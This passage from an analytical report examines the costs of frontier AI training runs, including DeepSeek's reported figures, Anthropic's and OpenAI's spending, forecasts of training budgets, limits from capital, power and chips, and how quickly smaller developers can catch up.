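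If that tenfold rise took place between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the record cost grew 2.7× a year. If no more expensive run followed by July 2026, the rate over the longer period drops to 2.0× a year. But the slower rate may reflect secrecy more than restraint in spending, because a run is counted only when outsiders can estimate its compute.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of models it released, including GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. There is no estimate for the individual runs, but if the total is right, none of them can have cost more than that.

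Denain and Wu also estimate the cost of final training runs at two smaller Chinese companies. MiniMax's runs for all the models it released in 2025 cost about $32 million, and Z.ai's for a slightly earlier twelve-month period cost about $27 million. MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02 alone cost about $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million.

There appears to be no reliable public estimate of the cost of a training run for the leading models of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September. Grok 4 still holds the compute record in Epoch AI's data, although spending on AI computing has risen several-fold since its release. Company accounts can narrow the range of possible costs a little, but they do not report the cost of individual models.

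### DeepSeek's low figures

The most famous low figures come from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Nearly all the hours, 2.664 million, went into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text. Extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000 hours, and later fine-tuning took 5,000.

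The number of hours is believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Performing that many operations in 2.664 million GPU-hours requires running each H800 at about 35% of its peak 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, and utilisation would be about 23% of the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use. Either figure would be plausible for a well-run cluster.

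V3 was cheaper to train than GPT-4 mainly because it needed fewer operations, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times as much as V3, and cost about seven times as much by the amortised method. The cost per operation was therefore similar, at roughly $2 per 10¹⁸ FLOP for GPT-4 and $1.70 for V3. This compares GPT-4's amortised cost with V3's rental cost, so it understates V3's advantage in cost per operation if rents are about twice amortised costs. Even then, most of the saving came from using less compute.

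DeepSeek stated that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and hardware purchases. The company trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost $61 million at $30,000 each, or about $125 million with servers and networking. These totals are 11 and 22 times the published figure.

The cost of the experiments is harder to estimate. In Denain and Wu's sample, final runs accounted for between 9.6% and 22.6% of each company's spending on research compute. If V3 was typical, the research compute behind it cost between $25 million and $58 million. DeepSeek may have needed less, because a company behind the frontier can copy methods that others have already tested. Other companies may therefore have paid for part of a cheap model's development.

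DeepSeek's figure for R1, its reasoning model, covers even less, because the work started from the finished V3 base model. The company's paper in *Nature* (2025) reports $294,000 for 147,000 chip-hours, again at $2 an hour. Of these hours, 101,000 went into R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, 5,000 into making training data and 41,000 into R1 itself. Adding V3's cost brings the total to about $5.9 million, 20 times the R1 figure.

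Both figures can be accurate as estimates of what the computing for one successful run would cost at a given rental price. V3's figure is therefore comparable to GPT-4's $40 million, but not to an acquisition cost of $800 million or a company's yearly research budget. A team with $5.9 million and no other resources could not have developed R1 from scratch.

### How companies divide their spending

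Company accounts include the experiments and failures that the cost of a final run leaves out, but their reliability varies. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, the journalist Ed Zitron reported OpenAI's leaked, audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI has filed for a share offering, but only confidentially. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI relies on the company's own "optimistic" projections, which The Information obtained in December 2025.

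Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public, provided better data on the company. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and has since amended it several times. Such filings normally contain audited annual accounts and unaudited figures for the months since, so it is safest to treat the 2026 figures as unaudited. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, still warns that the information is incomplete and may change.

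| Company and period | Reported spending | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion on research compute | Estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion in total costs | Audited, leaked |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion in total expenses, including $4.1 billion on training | Projection, leaked |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion on all compute | Company filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion on all compute | Amended company filing |
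| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million on research compute | Share-offering document |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million on research compute | Share-offering document |

#### Research compute and final runs

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. The Chinese companies disclosed their research spending, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of final runs from each model's compute. They assumed rents of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training.

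Two details could change the percentages considerably. The article's main text assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%, which would make those runs cost more. The MiniMax share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%) without the Hailuo family of models. The percentages are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

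These shares seem inconsistent with *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, which assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. That study estimated that amortised hardware costs over the whole development rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, a little over twice the cost of GPT-4's final run. Denain and Wu's shares imply that companies spend 4 to 10 times as much on research compute as on final runs.

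Part of the difference is definitional, because a company's research compute includes work on future models and unsuccessful projects, though the company has to pay for those too. If the higher multiples also hold for individual models, the study understated the cost of developing them and overstated the share that went to staff.

#### Research compute and serving users

*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates how Anthropic divided its compute. The filing gives the totals and the cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated an upper limit for free use and attributed the rest to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

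| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| All compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to two-thirds. Spending on these uses grew almost fivefold, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold and revenue grew 14-fold. More efficient models and chips probably explain part of the slow growth in serving costs. But Anthropic also reported that demand exceeded its available compute, so with more capacity it would have spent more on serving customers.

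Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how it allocates it, so the filing does not show what any model cost to train. If final runs took the same share of research compute as at the other companies (9.6% to 22.6%), all of Anthropic's final runs in the first half of 2026 would have cost between $570 million and $1.3 billion combined. That range is probably too high if the company used a lot of compute for everyday internal work.

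OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show less clearly how spending was divided between research and serving. Cape Fear Advisors report that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, received close to half of the $34 billion in costs and about 81% of the cost of revenue. Those payments cover both research and serving, and possibly items other than compute. The $34 billion is nearly seven times the estimated spending on research compute in 2024, but comparing the two would greatly exaggerate growth because the 2025 figure also includes salaries, sales and all other costs.

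#### Higher prices in the third quarter

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company's computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter, 382% more than a year earlier. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months, more than half of all operating expenses.

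Part of the jump came from a higher price per unit of compute. The third quarter included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which Anthropic described as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that this capacity was the main reason for the quarter's $567 million operating loss, which followed a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter. The company's revenue per dollar of compute was $2.08 in the second quarter and works out to about $1.72 in the third.

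Spending on compute therefore grows faster than the amount of computing when prices are rising. Suppose short-term capacity cost 50% more per unit than long-term capacity. At long-term prices, the quarter's computing would have cost about $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion, and spending would have grown 4-fold in a year instead of 4.8-fold. Anthropic has not published the actual premium, but it expects to use more short-term compute in the near future.

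#### Commitments to future compute

By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These are commitments to future spending, and the capacity will be used to serve customers as well as to train models. About $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030, and CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

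According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic can end its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in early 2027. But it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract. A smaller developer seeking the same chips on similar terms would have to convince suppliers that it could keep paying for years. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

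## Forecasts of the training budget and the limits they meet

Since at least 2018, forecasters have tried to work out when the growth in training budgets must end.

### Why budgets rise as compute gets cheaper

One reason is that performance improves slowly with compute. Researchers often describe the relation with a power law:

error = b × compute^(−α)

where b is a constant and α is a small positive number. If α were 0.05, ten times as much compute would reduce the error by only 11%, and halving the error would take about a million times as much. Steady progress from scale alone therefore requires exponential growth in compute, much faster than chips improve, and bigger budgets have to make up the difference.

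In other sciences, people usually see fast-rising research inputs as a bad sign for future progress. A post on AI Impacts, a site about AI forecasting, argues that the same view should apply to AI unless someone gives a good reason otherwise. One possible reason is that a small reduction in error can make a model much more useful to paying customers.

Demand for computing also responds strongly to price. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and total spending on it rises. If each 1% fall in price raises purchases by ε%, then

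total spending ∝ price^(1 − ε)

and a lower price raises spending only if ε is greater than 1. Sales of AI computing power have grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year while the price has fallen at 0.40. If the falling price explained all the growth in sales, ε would be 2.3. The true value is probably lower, because models also became more useful over the same period.

Competition also pushes budgets up. Rivals can buy the same improved chips, so a developer with a flat budget gains no advantage from them. The effect is hard to measure, but some companies are spending well before they expect a profit. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta told investors its Muse models need a lot of compute to run and will become profitable only after large gains in efficiency and revenue. Meta still raised the lower end of its planned capital expenditure (capex) for 2026 by $5 billion.

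The newest reason is revenue. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, less than the estimated $40 million cost of training GPT-4. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. A billion-dollar training run would cost about 1% of that. Better models bring in revenue that pays for the compute needed to train even better ones.

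The combined figure is slightly unreliable because OpenAI books only its share of cloud sales, while Anthropic books the full amount. Growth may have slowed during 2026. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again.

### Forecasts based on the compute trend

In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford to continue. Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, Google's Go-playing program, and put its cost at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while the compute a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4 to 12 years. If h is that second period, then

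years for cost to rise tenfold = 1 ÷ (1/0.97 − 1/h)

which gives 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey's published range is 1.1 to 1.4 years, because the calculation treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year instead of the number of years per increase. The slip makes little difference to the result.

Carey put the ceiling on a private company's training budget at $20 billion, about what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. For the US government, the ceiling was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, a share similar to the Manhattan Project's. On Carey's figures, private companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. A thousandfold gain from specialised hardware could add another 3 to 4 years, so the trend had to end within a decade.

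The trend ended almost at once. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. That was far below Carey's ceiling for private spending, but no developer yet had the revenue to justify the expense.

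Carey's forecast was correct because it was an upper limit and allowed for an earlier end. But its ceilings were a poor guide to when the trend would break, because developers stopped following it long before they ran out of money. The forecast that the trend would continue did much worse. Carey quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman telling a congressional committee that he expected it to last another five years on proven hardware. That would have meant about 17 doublings from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2023, roughly a thousand times what GPT-4 used.

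In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the same trend using the price of renting Google's TPUs. They assumed that compute doubled every 3.4 months (about 11.5× a year) and that the price per unit of compute stayed constant. The largest run would then cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American laser laboratory, by October 2022. Its cost would pass the $13.25 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson in May 2023 and US GDP in June 2026.

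Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend that much, so they argued that the trend would break within two to three years. Cheaper chips would barely delay the break. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later than without that improvement.

They were right that the trend could not last, but their own figures suggest that it had already broken by the time GPT-3 came out. A model on the trend would have been more than five times as large as GPT-3, yet they wrote that the doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted until then. The slowdown was also milder than their report suggested, since training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020.

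### Forecasts based on past costs

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated costs for 124 AI systems released between 2009 and 2022. It divided each system's compute by the compute a dollar bought at the time, assuming that chips lasted two years and ran at 35% of peak speed. Costs grew about 3.1× a year for all systems but only 1.6× for 25 large ones.

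The best-guess forecast put the most expensive training run of 2025 at $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 4's amortised cost was close to that, at roughly $400 million. Part of the match is luck, because the forecast counted only the price of the chips, while the Grok 4 figure is based on rental prices.

The growth rate forecasts were less accurate. Extending the trend for large systems gave a typical cost of $80 million by 2030. Grok 4 cost about five times that in 2025, though this was still within the forecast's very wide interval. The main problem was that the data had unusually large systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, near its start, which made later growth look slow. OpenAI's trend had AlphaGo Zero at its end, which made growth look fast.

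The same study extrapolated its best guess to project that in 2040 (90% interval 2033 to 2062) a run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. That threshold comes from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive. Epoch AI describes Cotra as expecting growth in spending to slow greatly during the 2020s, but there has been no clear slowdown so far. The 2040 forecast cannot be scored yet, because Grok 4 cost less than 0.2% of the threshold.

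Meyer quotes a bolder forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model." If he meant the cost of one final run, both figures were much too high. OpenAI spent an estimated $500 million on all its final runs in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on all its training and research compute, and OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in total.

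Amodei's remark looks more accurate if he meant the cost of the hardware. Epoch AI lists xAI's Colossus 1 data centre as having computing power equal to that of 200,000 H100 chips in February 2025. At about $60,000 per chip, including servers and networking, that comes to $12 billion. Amodei did not say which cost he meant, and he said only that such a model "may" exist, so the forecast cannot be clearly judged right or wrong.

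The 2024 study of training costs by Epoch AI and Stanford projected runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027. No public estimate confirms such a run yet, but the leading companies could easily afford one. Meyer also reports an Epoch AI projection of $140 billion by 2030. The institute's director called that projection a naive extrapolation, and it is too early to judge its accuracy.

The investment firm ARK Invest uses Wright's law to forecast falling AI training costs. It forecasts the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, so the rising cost of the largest runs neither confirms nor refutes these predictions. They also come from a company that can profit from optimism about technology.

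### Projecting the budget to 2031

Small differences in growth rate lead to large differences in cost within a few years. The table extrapolates from two estimates of amortised cost, $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about $400 million for Grok 4 in July 2025. The results are simple calculations, not published forecasts. The 1.6× rate comes from the 2023 study's large systems, and the other two rates are the lowest and highest of the more recent estimates.

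| Growth per year | Start of 2027, from GPT-4 | Start of 2031, from GPT-4 | Start of 2027, from Grok 4 | Start of 2031, from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | $230 million | $1.5 billion | $800 million | $5 billion |
| 2.4× | $1.1 billion | $37 billion | $1.5 billion | $49 billion |
| 3.5× | $4.7 billion | $700 billion | $2.6 billion | $390 billion |

Changing the starting point alters the two faster projections by less than a factor of 2, but in the projection that starts from GPT-4, raising annual growth from 2.4× to 3.5× multiplies the 2031 cost by 19.

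The projections for 2027 are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Running all of it for 90 days at 35% utilisation would provide about 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly four times the compute used to train Grok 4. At $2 per H100-hour, the rent would be $3 billion, and the amortised cost would be perhaps half that.

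The upper projections for 2031 are much harder to believe, because the developer needs hardware worth far more than the cost of the run. GPT-4's hardware cost 20 times as much as its training run. At that ratio, a $37 billion run would need about $740 billion of hardware. A longer run at the same cost would need less hardware. But under the depreciation rule used for the GPT-4 estimate, even a year-long run uses up about a third of the hardware's value, so a $700 billion run of that length would need more than $2 trillion of hardware.

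### The limit on capital

Most of the money for AI hardware comes from a few large technology companies. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending totalling $720–740 billion in 2026, and thinks the total will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. Most of this pays for AI chips and data centres, which the companies use for advertising, cloud customers and many other purposes as well as training.

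From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex at these four companies and Oracle grew about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. Their combined operating cash flow, the cash that a business generates before investing, grew about 23% a year. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

That forecast proved largely accurate. The table gives third-quarter figures that the Financial Times compiled and Finance.ua reported in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is roughly operating cash flow minus capex.

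| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | Over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Together the four spent about $26 billion more than they took in, and Alphabet and Meta had negative cash flow earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied. However, a single quarter may not be representative, and Alphabet's shortfall also included a European fine and the cost of building up stock for TPU sales.

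All these companies remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of hardware over several years. Even with negative cash flow, they can keep spending by borrowing or selling shares. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Investors have become more selective, though. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its results, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. Slower growth in Google's search business contributed to Alphabet's fall, so AI spending was not the only cause.

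AI developers can also raise outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing an Anthropic expansion announced when the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt.

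Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Only part of the difference reflects the value of Broadcom's promise, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last. Still, investors took some direct risk on Anthropic, and Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

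The conclusion is persuasive for the next year or two but weaker for the longer term, because 87% of the chip debt depends on Broadcom's support, and Google backs the rent on the data centres that house the chips. Google's free cash flow has since turned negative, and Fitzgerald reports that the company already has $924 billion in future purchase commitments. Suppliers cannot guarantee ever-larger debts indefinitely, especially since a downturn in AI would hurt them and their customers at the same time.

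### Power, chips and construction time

AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's share has grown especially fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts its data-centre capacity at 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its electrical capacity tripled while its computing power roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

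If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and over 460 at the end of 2030, many times what all AI computing uses today. OpenAI internally forecasts a more modest "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. To reach 12 gigawatts, its capacity would have to grow 2.5× a year. Epoch AI estimates that a new data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt, so the extra capacity would cost about $380 billion, though OpenAI rents most of its compute and would not pay that sum up front.

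The size of a single site can also limit a training run, because the chips must constantly exchange data. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. If runs also last 1.4 times as long each year, the training compute one site can supply grows about 4.6× a year, close to the 5× trend. If runs do not get longer, developers would have to build faster or split runs between sites to keep up with that trend.

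Chip supply limits the whole industry. Sales of computing power are growing only half as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs. Epoch AI reports that the main bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors in one unit. Processor manufacturing was less of a constraint. Memory has since grown to 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI, so the current memory shortage affects the most expensive part of the chip.

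A single training run uses a small fraction of the world's AI compute. Grok 4 took about 400 million H100-hours, roughly 0.3% of what the estimated 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could provide in a year. Developers could also give final runs a larger share of their own compute. Raising that share from 10% to 50% would allow a run five times as large, a one-time gain equal to just one year of growth at the current rate.

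More money cannot easily speed up construction. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes two years to build, and training compute grows 25-fold in that time at the current rate. A developer must therefore commit to a site long before it knows whether its revenue will justify it. Microsoft has already cut its capex forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, though its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply.

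### How long growth can continue

The best case for a slowdown comes from Epoch AI's comparison of the leading developers with the rest of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4× a year, compared with 3× for the world's stock. If the two companies start with a combined 20% and both grow at OpenAI's rate while the world's stock keeps tripling, they will use about 80% of the world's compute within five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5× a year, they will use all of it in less than three and a half years.

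After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. Keeping up 4× growth would then require spending to grow much faster than it does now:

growth in spending = 4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7× a year

Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and over $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of current US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

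The case for continued growth is that demand keeps exceeding expectations. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year and supply only 3–4×. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and Anthropic's compute spending is growing even faster. Professional forecasters have also been too cautious. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 AI capex rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

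The two cases differ mainly over revenue. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue keeps tripling each year, it will reach about $315 billion in August 2027 and $945 billion in August 2028. That could pay for several more years of rising training budgets at those two companies, but not for $2.7 trillion of capital spending across the industry in 2028, even if other AI companies together earned the same amount. At this pace, You and Bye calculate, frontier AI revenue would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so either revenue growth slows or AI transforms the economy.

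Rapid growth through 2027 looks likely because companies have already financed and started building much of the capacity. Training compute looks unlikely to sustain 5× growth beyond 2028 or 2029 without an economic transformation. The slowdown could come later if developers take compute from other uses, or sooner if revenue or investor confidence falls.

### If budgets stopped growing

With a frozen budget, training compute would grow only as fast as compute per dollar. Assuming that chips keep improving at 49% a year and utilisation does not change:

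| | Current trend | Frozen budget |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute per year | 5× | 1.49× |
| Time for a tenfold increase | 1.4 years | 5.8 years |
| Growth over four years | 625× | 4.9× |

Growth could slow further if weaker chip sales also slowed the fall in price, as Wright's law implies they would. If the developer froze its spending on hardware purchases instead of the amortised cost, it could offset some of the slowdown with longer runs. Extending them by 1.4× a year would raise growth to about 2.1× a year for as long as that remained practical.

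The slowdown would be more gradual if the industry's annual capex levelled off instead. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect roughly this, with spending of $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Companies would still be adding new chips to their existing ones. If annual sales of computing power had been growing 2.5× a year beforehand, the total stock would grow about 1.9× in the first year of flat spending, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. The largest training runs could grow with the stock, so their amortised cost might keep rising for several years after capex stops rising.

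If better training methods kept cutting the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 3 each year, a frozen budget would buy the equivalent of about 4.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, compared with 15 times on the current trend. But researchers use large amounts of compute to find and test those methods, so a long freeze on research budgets could slow that progress too.

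## How soon others can afford a given capability

Few developers can pay for a frontier training run, but the cost of matching an older run's results keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The cost fell because chips improved and newer training methods needed less compute.

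### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown, who wrote that paper, split the path from money to performance into two steps:

performance = f(g(budget))

Here g turns dollars into FLOP and improves with hardware, while f turns FLOP into performance and improves with algorithms. An improvement in either function lowers the cost of a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect).

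The biggest spenders reach each new capability first, so Pilz, Heim and Brown expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among them and spread to smaller developers later. The delay gives time to prepare defences.

In practice, the leaders have further advantages. They raise their budgets faster than others, some design their own chips, and they have become more secretive. OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Released or stolen model parameters reduce the leaders' advantage.

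Latecomers also benefit when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains little by spending more on that task. But in financial trading or a lawsuit, where one side gains only by beating the other, even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot.

### The catch-up formula

A short formula puts a number on the access effect. Suppose the first run with a capability cost B, hardware price-performance improves by a factor of h each year and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of a. After t years, the same performance costs

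B ÷ (h × a)^t

A developer with a smaller budget b can afford it once the cost has fallen to b. Solving for t gives the catch-up time:

t = ln(B ÷ b) ÷ ln(h × a)

With h = 1.49 and a = 3, the cost falls by a factor of 4.47 each year. A run that cost $1 billion then costs $10 million after

ln 100 ÷ ln 4.47 ≈ 3.1 years

Reaching a given capability costs $100,000 after 6.2 years and $1,000 after 9.2 years. Most of this decline comes from better algorithms, since hardware gains alone would take about 11.5 years to bring the cost down to $10 million.

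In those 3.1 years, frontier budgets growing 3.5× a year rise about 47-fold. The leader also gets 100 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) per dollar, so its newest run has about 4,700 times the effective compute of the original. If frontier budgets stopped growing, the newest run would still have 100 times as much as the original.

Two historical cases roughly fit the formula. The cost of ImageNet training fell 200-fold in four years, and the formula gives 3.5 years. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The formula gives 1.5 years for a tenfold fall. Both models were far smaller than today's frontier models, and the second case relies on Mosaic's own claim.

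The formula treats the smaller budget as fixed. If the budget doubles every year, the wait for a hundredfold fall drops from 3.1 to 2.1 years. If rents instead kept climbing 58% a year, as they did for the B300 in the year to November 2026, a developer who rents chips would wait more than seven years.

### How fast algorithms improve

The value of a matters more than the value of h and is harder to measure. The table shows how the catch-up time changes with a when h is 1.49.

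| Algorithmic gain per year (a) | Wait with a tenth of the budget | Wait with a hundredth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |
| 2.1× | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 3× | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 6× | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 16× | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 6 months | 1.0 years |

Several estimates of yearly algorithmic progress are close to 3×. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and with the 3× in *The Price of Progress*, and notes that the three agree closely. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2.8× is for training models to predict text, while the 3× is for running finished models.

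Other estimates are 6× a year, and some are as high as 16× to 60×. Estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be higher than those based on accuracy in predicting text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to combine many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared.

Benchmark scores capture improvements that text prediction misses, such as those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although the models cost much more to run. Developers can also raise scores by training on a stronger model's answers or on material that resembles the test. A very high value of a may describe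 how fast a follower can match a score, but it overstates how fast training methods alone improve.

Some estimates are lower than 3×. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reconstruct progress from individual inventions and get 2.1× a year between 2012 and 2023. They also cite an argument that the older estimate, a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, may be about ten times too high because models trained with more compute also tended to use better methods. That correction gives about 2× a year. A range of 2× to 6× seems reasonable for a developer who trains without help from a stronger model. That range puts the wait for a hundredfold fall in cost at roughly two to four years.

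### Measured delays

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by much less than that. Epoch AI measures the delay with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The table includes narrower tests listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Comparison | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Models that fit on a gaming GPU, several benchmarks | August 2025 | 6–12 months |
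| Open-weight models, ECI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, ECI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

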